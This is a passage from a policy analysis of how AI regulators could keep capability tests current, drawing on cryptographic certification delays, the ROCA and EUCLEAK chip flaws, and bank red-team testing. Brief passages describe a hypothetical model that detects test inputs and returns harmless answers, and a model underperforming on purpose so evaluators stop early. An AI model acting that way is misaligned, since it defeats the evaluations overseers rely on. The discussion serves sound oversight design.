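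Researchers have measured some of the waits by taking regular snapshots of NIST's public list. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for a family of encrypted SK hynix drives shows that by June 2026 the module had waited at least 254 days for its review to begin, not counting the earlier laboratory testing. NIST may not be responsible for the whole delay, since its *Modules In Process List* states that a review cannot start until the laboratory has paid a fee. One module cannot show what is typical, but *The NCCoE's Automation of the CMVP* (2024), by the testing laboratory atsec, describes waits of months and possibly years. NIST had already reported a "significant backlog" in September 2020, days before the new standard opened for submissions.

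To clear a queue, an authority may have to review products less rigorously. According to atsec, NIST does this for modules that receive interim certificates, so those certificates provide less assurance.

### A patch makes a new product

A certificate covers the version the laboratory examined, so it no longer quite matches the product once the vendor repairs a flaw. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020) warns that vendors may therefore put off security improvements, which leaves customers with known weaknesses for longer than necessary. A company that issued monthly patches would produce eight new versions in the 254 days that the SK hynix module waited.

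Under a Common Criteria procedure called assurance continuity, vendors can make minor changes to a certified product without a full new evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 such updates for products with known vulnerabilities. One update fixed three flaws three years after certification, although all three had been public before the product was certified. Another left a vulnerable feature in place and revised the manual so that customers would keep it switched off. Several dismissed a flaw because it was outside the security target, with the reasoning in a report that is not public.

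Buyers may have to choose between an approved product and a better one. FedRAMP lets cloud companies whose new cryptographic module is still awaiting validation keep using the old module or switch early to the new one. It asks them to record either choice as an open vulnerability. NIST treats data encrypted with an unvalidated module as unprotected, even if that module is just the old one with a serious flaw fixed.

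An AI authority would face this problem whenever a developer changed a model after its test. An automated question suite would be quicker to repeat than a laboratory evaluation, since officials could rerun it on the new version in a day or so. Any expert testing would take much longer.

### Automating the paperwork

NIST acknowledges that its process is too slow. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2025) describes validation as "heavily manual" and unable to keep pace with companies' product development. Three groups are working on the automation project. One sorts the standard's many test requirements so that a laboratory submits evidence only on those that apply to its module. Another has built a system that checks each submission on arrival and reports inconsistencies that a reviewer would otherwise have to find. The third has moved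 NIST's old databases and software to a cloud service.

The team began with software modules, and a person still has to judge some kinds of evidence. NIST (2026) published a fuller guide on 15 April, five months before the old certificates were due to retire. Labs could practise on a demonstration server. The queue FedRAMP described in July suggests automation had not yet solved the problem.

NIST is also working towards letting accredited companies test their own modules and send it the results directly. This could save time, but it gives developers more control over the evidence. Faster processing also doesn't change the requirements, so a module vulnerable to a new kind of attack that they don't cover will still be certified, only sooner.

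### Two flaws that evaluators missed

Infineon, a German company, makes security chips for identity cards, passports, computers and login keys. Outside researchers found two serious flaws in the cryptographic software that runs on the chips.

| | ROCA | EUCLEAK |
|---|---|---|
| **What went wrong** | The software generated keys with a hidden pattern | The time taken by a calculation depended on a secret |
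| **What an attacker needed** | Only the public half of the key | The device itself, specialist equipment and technical skill |
| **Time in certified products** | About 5 years (2012 to 2017) | About 14 years (2010 to 2024) |
| **Certificates or evaluations** | At least 16 certificates | About 80 evaluations |

ROCA affected RSA, a widely used system in which each user has a public key and a private one. The flaw made it practical to work out some private keys from public ones, which would let an attacker forge signatures or read encrypted messages. Nemec, Sys and colleagues found it in January 2017, told Infineon on 1 February and made it public on 16 October (*ROCA*, 2017). It had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified under both FIPS 140-2 and the Common Criteria. The team confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys, and Nemec (2017), in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*,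 estimates that at least tens of millions of devices were affected.

The team generated large numbers of keys on smartcards from several makers and studied the statistics, without taking a chip apart or seeing its code. An evaluation that included such a check might have caught the problem years earlier, but only if somebody had thought to look for this kind of pattern.

Certification also made it harder to find out who was affected. Janovsky and colleagues link 16 certificates directly to ROCA and find 119 more that refer to those 16, though some of the references may be harmless. In June 2017 an Austrian organisation warned all EU members about two vulnerable products. Estonia's national identity card was also vulnerable, but it used a different certified chip with the same software, and the warning did not alert the government. It learned of the problem only in early September, shortly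 before local elections in which people could vote online with the card. Many companies build products on the same AI model, so an authority that found a fault in one product would need to know which others used that model.

Roche (2024, *EUCLEAK*) found the second flaw after two years' work on a different part of the same company's software. Attackers can sometimes learn a secret by measuring a chip's electromagnetic signals while it calculates, and the highest levels of Common Criteria evaluation are supposed to test resistance to this. The chips and the faulty software had been through about 80 evaluations at the two highest levels of vulnerability testing, plus almost 30 smaller reviews to maintain certificates. Roche reported the flaw in April 2024, and Infineon confirmed in July that it had a fix. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified by the German authorities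 then needed new certificates for their updated software.

If each of the 80 evaluations had independently had a 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it would have been 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2 per cent. So either each evaluation had a much lower chance than 5 per cent, or the evaluators kept looking in the same places. The second explanation is plausible, because the same laboratory usually re-evaluates a product, using methods that are largely confidential. An AI authority that ran one suite on 80 successive models would likewise learn very little about any weakness the suite did not cover.

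Neither case shows that certification is useless. Nobody knows how many flaws the laboratories found and vendors quietly repaired before products went on sale. EUCLEAK also requires physical access to the device, and Roche advises people to keep using their login keys because the keys protect well against fake websites, a far more common danger.

### Testing banks with current attacks

The Bank of England took another approach in 2014, when it launched CBEST, a scheme for testing the defences of important financial firms. A specialist company first studies which criminals or hostile states are likely to attack a particular bank and how they currently operate. Testers then imitate those attackers against the bank's live systems, changing their methods as red-teamers do. Most of the bank's security staff do not know that a test is under way.

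The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms selected by the authorities to undergo this threat-led testing, and it specifies much of the process.

| | What the EU rules fix |
|---|---|
| **Who tests** | Qualified and insured testers, from outside the firm in the case of the largest banks |
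| **Scope** | Critical or important functions, on live systems, with the authority's approval |
| **Threat intelligence** | Attacks must reflect current threats to that firm |
| **Frequency** | Normally at least every three years, though the authority can change this |
| **Repair** | The firm must send the authority its findings and a plan to fix them |

The testers choose the attacks. They might begin with a deceptive email to an employee, and try a supplier's account if that fails. When criminals change their methods, the next intelligence report will describe the new ones, so no official has to write a new list of attacks. The authority only has to revise the rules of the process, which go out of date much more slowly.

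The test has no pass mark. The authority certifies that the bank carried it out properly, so that other EU countries can accept it without requiring another. Since the bank does not lose its licence if an attack succeeds, it has less reason to hire weak testers or argue over the result. But it also has less certainty than a fixed standard would give it, because supervisors may disagree with it about which repairs are urgent.

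The Bank of England publishes anonymous summaries of what CBEST testers find. They describe many ordinary weaknesses, such as poor passwords, software missing the latest security patches, and employees with access to systems they do not need. This is good evidence that the tests find real problems that remain despite existing checks, but weaker evidence that the tests make banks safer. The summaries do not compare tested banks with untested ones, and similar findings from year to year may come from different firms.

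The tests are expensive, but certification can cost as much or more. The detailed EU rules require at least 12 weeks of active attack. If four testers work full time at €1,200 a day each, those weeks cost €288,000, and the bank must also pay for the intelligence report, its own staff and the repairs. Janovsky and colleagues put a Common Criteria evaluation at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and Anderson estimated in a 2020 chapter that a new company selling specialised encryption hardware would need several million euros.

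### Chips, banks and AI models

Delays in security certification are a more relevant warning for AI testing than delays in drug approval, because AI developers release new versions much as software companies do. At the rate UK AISI estimated in February, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete would more than triple during a 254-day wait and grow about 200-fold in the three years between bank tests.

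A change to an AI model is also harder to isolate than a change to a chip's software. An engineer who fixes one calculation in the software can often show which functions the fix affects, so a laboratory can concentrate on those. But further training to stop a model helping with fraud might alter how it answers chemistry questions. Reviewing only the changed part would therefore give less assurance for a model than for a chip.

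Threat-led testing relies on a record of past attacks. Banks face thousands of attempts, and investigators know a good deal about how criminals get in and what they do next. Similar intelligence exists for AI-assisted hacking, but very little exists about people using AI to make biological weapons, so testers would have to invent more of that scenario.

A bank can fix most of the problems its testers find, by closing an account or installing a patch. A developer can likewise strengthen a model's safeguards, but it may not be able to remove a dangerous ability without damaging useful ones. Owners of devices affected by the ROCA vulnerability also had good reason to update or replace them, whereas someone who wants to misuse a downloaded model has no reason to install a safer version.

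## Which designs could keep an official test current?

If officials kept a reserve of harder, secret test items, they could measure a sudden jump within about a week, provided they already test for that ability. They would still miss abilities that none of the items covers, which red-teamers are more likely to find. Other designs set rules for how to test, what a developer must prove or who may evaluate, and let someone else choose the test items. Such rules go out of date more slowly, but they depend on the people who choose the items.

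### Versioned suites with expiry dates

Under this design, the authority writes more items than it needs at once. It might prepare 600 intrusion exercises, use 200 in version 1 and keep the rest sealed. It publishes the scoring rule, the threshold and an expiry date, perhaps six months away. It can estimate that date with the useful-life formula given earlier. Its staff then write new exercises and retire existing ones that have leaked or that every model solves. Before version 2 replaces version 1, officials run several models on both to put old and new scores on one scale. If version 2 is late, version 1 expires anyway, and a low score on it no longer clears a model.

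Several organisations already recommend or use parts of this design. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends numbered versions, and recommends checking whether a test is saturated before choosing it for frontier models. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's AI safety institute, advises evaluators to withhold test sets that could end up in training data. NIST's AITE programme grades models on exclusive data, as Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Euro NCAP revises its crash tests on a published schedule.

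But models improve in jumps, so a suite with a fixed expiry date can saturate after three months and remain in force for another three. The authority could also make a version expire as soon as any model solves 80 per cent of it. That works only if harder items are ready, and timing people on long tasks is slow, as the earlier example showed.

### Rules for how to test

The law can instead specify the testing method and let evaluators choose the tasks. An evaluator would have to state which decision the result will inform and which ability the test measures. It would then have to choose suitable tasks, tune its prompts on some of them and report results on the rest.

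The International Network's practices of July 2026 cover most of these steps. Evaluators should start with small trial runs, keep full records of each run and its settings, and check a sample of automated scores against human judgement. The Network also considers it best practice to write and approve the plan, including a draft report, before receiving the model. This prevents evaluators from picking tasks after seeing which ones the model fails.

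Three NIST documents take a similar approach. AI 200-2, a draft from August 2026, sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments. NIST explains that a model goes through several "events", and testers use "tools" to collect data on the concepts they want to measure. ANSI, which coordinates American standards, contrasts this with one-size-fits-all tests. SP 2400-801, a draft from November, concerns uplift, or how much a model improves people's ability to do a task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on that draft until 22 February 2027.

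In the other document, AI 800-3, NIST argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their analysis. According to ExecutiveGov, the document distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions.

This distinction matters if evaluators choose their own items. Suppose a model solves 160 of 200 exercises every time and fails the other 40 every time. Its accuracy on those exercises is exactly 80 per cent. But if the 200 are a random sample of all similar exercises, the estimate of its accuracy on all of them has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way, at 95 per cent confidence. Two laboratories that each drew their own 200 could easily get scores 5 points apart for the same model, and occasionally 8. A law with a fixed threshold would need to allow for this variation.

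*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposed an EU body to set standards for evaluations of general-purpose models, and named four qualities that these evaluations should have. The EU's Code of Practice now requires three of them: internal validity (the result reflects the model, not a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility.

An evaluator could follow all these rules and still choose easy tasks, as Chinese providers can when they write their own questions. The authority could respond by requiring the evaluator to keep adding harder tasks until the model fails at least half of them. Officials would not have to amend this rule as models improved. But it would work only if the failures were genuine, because a model that performed below its ability would make the evaluator stop too early.

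Testing rules can also lag behind the models. The Network's practices do not cover red-teaming or uplift studies, and they leave the problems specific to testing AI agents to other guides. An official needs agent tests to find out whether a model can break into a computer network on its own. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network will pay particular attention to agents in its next round of work.

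### Making the developer justify its tests

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes requiring developers to state the assumptions that connect their test results to their safety claims. Outside experts would review the reasoning. If the tests showed unacceptable danger, or the developer could not justify its assumptions, development would have to stop.

Suppose a model fails most of 200 intrusion exercises, and its developer therefore claims that it cannot break into a defended company network without expert help. The table applies three of the assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart identify to this claim.

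| Assumption | In this case | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| **The threat modelling is comprehensive** | The exercises cover every important way into a network | A comparison with recent real attacks |
| **The tasks are valid proxies** | A model that fails the exercises would also fail against a real network | Trials of several models on both |
| **The elicitation is adequate** | Nobody with plausible resources could get a much higher score | An outside team that tries and fails |

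This design makes the developer responsible for dealing with an outdated test. If a new model solves nearly all the exercises, the exercises no longer support the claim, and the developer has to find better evidence before the model can proceed. An official does not have to write a replacement first. Drug companies bear the burden of proof in much the same way. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) likewise gives developers the main responsibility for evaluating their systems, because they know and control what they are building.

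Test results always depend on assumptions. *The limits of black box evaluations* describes a hypothetical model that recognises every input from a test and sends it to a separate component, which returns harmless answers. Its test results would be perfect but would reveal nothing about how it handled other inputs. A developer would therefore have to argue that its model does not work like this, perhaps with evidence from the model's internal activity.

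Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test should not support a release if nobody can justify what it assumes, and they accept that nobody can yet justify many of these assumptions well. Their position is consistent, but officials who applied it strictly might have to halt most frontier development, and few governments seem willing to go that far. If officials applied it leniently, developers could satisfy them with well-written documents, and officials would often know less about the model than the people who wrote the documents. A regulator could instead ask for stronger evidence as the possible harm increases.

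*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a more modest way to expose weak assumptions. Each evaluation report would describe and justify six things: who the auditors were, what they covered, their methods, the resources and access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. An official could then see, for instance, that a reassuring result came from a three-day test with no access to the model's reasoning.

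### Independent evaluators approved by the state

American states have begun to write laws for independent evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* compares these laws with proposals in Congress.

| Law or bill | Status | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| **California SB 813** | Enacted September 2026 | Evaluators can earn official status, but developers do not have to use them |
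| **Connecticut HB 5222** | Enacted May 2026 | A pilot scheme with up to five approved evaluators |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers need an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| **Ohio HB 628** | Introduced December 2025 | The state can revoke an evaluator's licence if its methods become obsolete |
| **FRONTIER AI Act (federal)** | Introduced July 2026 | Licensed evaluators would assess large frontier developers every six months |

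In the paper's version of such a scheme, the state would approve evaluators for particular kinds of work, so a firm that assesses AI tutors could not automatically test hacking ability. The independent fund described earlier, financed by developers' fees, would assign the evaluator. Before testing, the evaluator would record its question, the version of the model, its methods and the evidence it needs. Afterwards, it would report what passed, what failed and what it could not assess. The state would recheck a sample of the evaluator's work and could order new tests at the evaluator's expense. Evaluators could improve their methods without waiting for a new law, while the state concentrated on checking the quality of their work.

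The Federation of American Scientists, which objected to the NSA director's double role, proposes a similar division of work for the classified American hacking benchmark. The defence department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, and government agencies would still make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. They would be less independent of the government, which funds them. The Federation accepts that an extra assessor would add time and cost.

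Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also support outside checks in Carnegie's November report on California's law, and conclude that the state must strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors need deep access to developers' unpublished information. They define four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous checks designed to withstand deception.

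The largest risk is that evaluators become too close to the companies. Few people are qualified, and many of them share social and professional networks with developers' staff. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and could go elsewhere if they did not get the top rating. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. The group's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* adds that building evaluations that measure what assessors want remains very hard, even if the assessors are independent.

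An independent fund would remove the kind of choice the banks had, and the state could stop evaluators from selling advice to the companies they assess. The state could also test the evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations* suggests mixing simulated cases into their routine work without telling them which ones they are. For example, officials could submit a model with a hidden flaw they already know about and see which evaluators find it. This would show whether evaluators were missing things, though it would not reduce the assumptions they share with developers.

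### Compulsory red-teaming

A law can require red-teaming and set the process without listing the attacks. It would specify which models need testing, what qualifications testers need, how much access and time they get, and how soon the developer must repair the flaws they find. The same team would then attack the repaired version. European banks already undergo a version of this in threat-led testing.

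People who run the tests need legal protection. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), California's expert group called third-party risk assessments "essential" and recommended a safe harbour like the one cybersecurity testers have. Such protection would let outsiders look for failures the official team missed.

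Testers also need a common vocabulary. In November 2026 NIST published a draft guide, SP 2400-102e2026, that classifies attacks by features such as the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, with a focus on AI agents. A regulation could require red teams to describe their findings using the latest edition's terms, which would make reports easier to compare without restricting which attacks the teams try.

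A developer can still get a weak team by luck. Minimum hours and qualifications would help, and the authority could learn more by sending two teams that work separately. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, 4 of which the first team also found. The second team caught 4 of the first team's 12 findings, so it probably caught about a third of all the flaws. That suggests about 30 in total, of which the teams found 18 and missed about 12. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if both teams look in the same places, so they should have different backgrounds.

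### One new model under each design

Suppose the hypothetical authority issues its 200 intrusion exercises on 1 March, when the best model can complete two-hour hacking tasks. The longest exercise takes an expert 16 hours. On 1 June a developer finishes a model that can complete 20-hour tasks and plans to release it on 1 July. At the rate UK AISI estimated in February 2026, this tenfold gain would normally take about 16 months. The model is also now good at attacking the control systems of power stations, which none of the exercises covers and the developer has not noticed.

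Using the original exercises alone, officials with access to the model would know within a day or two that it had crossed the 40 per cent threshold. But the model would solve nearly all the exercises, so officials would not know how far above the threshold it was. The table gives plausible times for each design, assuming testers get access on 1 June.

| Design | When it measures the large gain | When it finds the power-station ability |
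|---|---|---|
| **Versioned suite** | About a week, with harder reserve items | 1 September at the earliest, if version 2 covers it |
| **Rules for testing** | Two to four weeks | Only if the evaluator chooses to test for it |
| **Developer's evidence** | Possibly before 1 June, during training | In June, if a reviewer questions the list of threats |
| **Approved evaluators** | June, September or the following March, depending on the trigger | At the same time, if the evaluator looks for it |
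| **Red-teaming** | The first week or two | Within weeks, if the team considers attacks on power stations |

The versioned suite is fast because the authority has already done the slow work of writing and timing hard tasks. An evaluator working under general rules might have to find such tasks, get a plan approved and tune its prompts, which could take most of June.

The developer could notice the gain earliest, since it can test interim versions of the model. It could then no longer claim the model lacked the ability, and would have to argue that its safeguards were strong enough. But the developer also wrote the list of threats, so the power-station ability would become known only if a reviewer asked about it.

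The timing of approved evaluators' assessments depends on what triggers them. If the last assessment was on 1 March, the next would come eight months after the model's release under an annual schedule, or two months after release under a six-monthly one. The authority would get a result in June only if the law required an assessment of every major new model. *Key Institutional Considerations* supports such a rule, because it holds that a finding should apply only to the version the evaluator tested.

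Red-teamers have the best chance of finding the power-station ability, especially if a briefing on current attackers mentions power companies, but they could still run out of time. If the authority copied the EU's 12-week minimum for banks, the exercise would last until late August, so the authority would need an interim report before the release on 1 July.

The designs would work better together. The authority could run its suite on every new model, have red-teamers test those that cross the threshold, and make the developer show why the remaining risks are acceptable. *Key Institutional Considerations* cites a survey whose respondents thought that independent evaluators combined with other mechanisms would catch real harms at least as well as evaluators alone. The survey only reports opinions, but the power-station example also supports combining the designs.

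### Staff, computing and access

Computing costs may limit these designs less than staffing does. A full evaluation can use up to 27 billion tokens, which would cost $135,000 at a hypothetical price of $5 per million. Evaluating 20 models a year would cost $2.7 million, a small part of UK AISI's £80 million annual budget. Experts who can write hacking tasks that take 40 hours or attack a new model are harder to find, and developers want to hire them too.

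According to UK AISI's summary, France's national institute for AI evaluation advises evaluators to ask which results would change the next decision, then start with light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile. If a model already needs review, for example, officials gain little from measuring its hacking score more precisely and could have the experts spend their time on red-teaming instead.

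All five designs also depend on timely access to the model. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to employees', but disputes over publishing the findings have already begun. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes a neutral arbitrator whose decisions would bind both sides. EU law already lets online platforms object to some data requests and offer alternatives. In the example above, a two-week dispute would use up half the time before release, so the arbitrator would need to decide within a few days.

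An evaluator should also be free to report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. If the law treated that result as a pass, a developer could benefit from withholding information. The authority should therefore treat an inconclusive rule-out test as a reason for more testing.

### Fair notice and appeals

As with secret tests, the authority can give developers fair notice by publishing the rules and the threshold, but not the current test items. It can also publish some retired exercises as examples.

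Early expiry makes fair notice more difficult. If officials suddenly replace easy exercises with hard ones, a score of 40 per cent no longer means the same thing. They could define the threshold as an ability, such as completing ten-hour hacking tasks half the time, and convert each version's scores to that scale. METR's estimates moved when it changed its suite, so the conversion would be imperfect, and a model close to the threshold should get further testing before officials decide. Officials could use new items immediately to choose models for review, but give developers notice before using those items to deny a licence.

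*Key Institutional Considerations* also sets out an appeals process. The developer can correct a fault or give reasons for disputing a finding. The evaluator retests any correction, and a panel of other approved evaluators considers technical disagreements. Anything left unresolved stays on the record. If an appeal concerns a secret exercise, the panel could examine the exercise in confidence, and the authority could then retire it.

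The law would also have to say whether the developer may release the model during an appeal. For a model that runs only on the developer's computers, officials could allow a limited release and withdraw it if the appeal fails. They could not withdraw a model that people had already downloaded, so the release of a downloadable model would have to wait until the appeal is decided.
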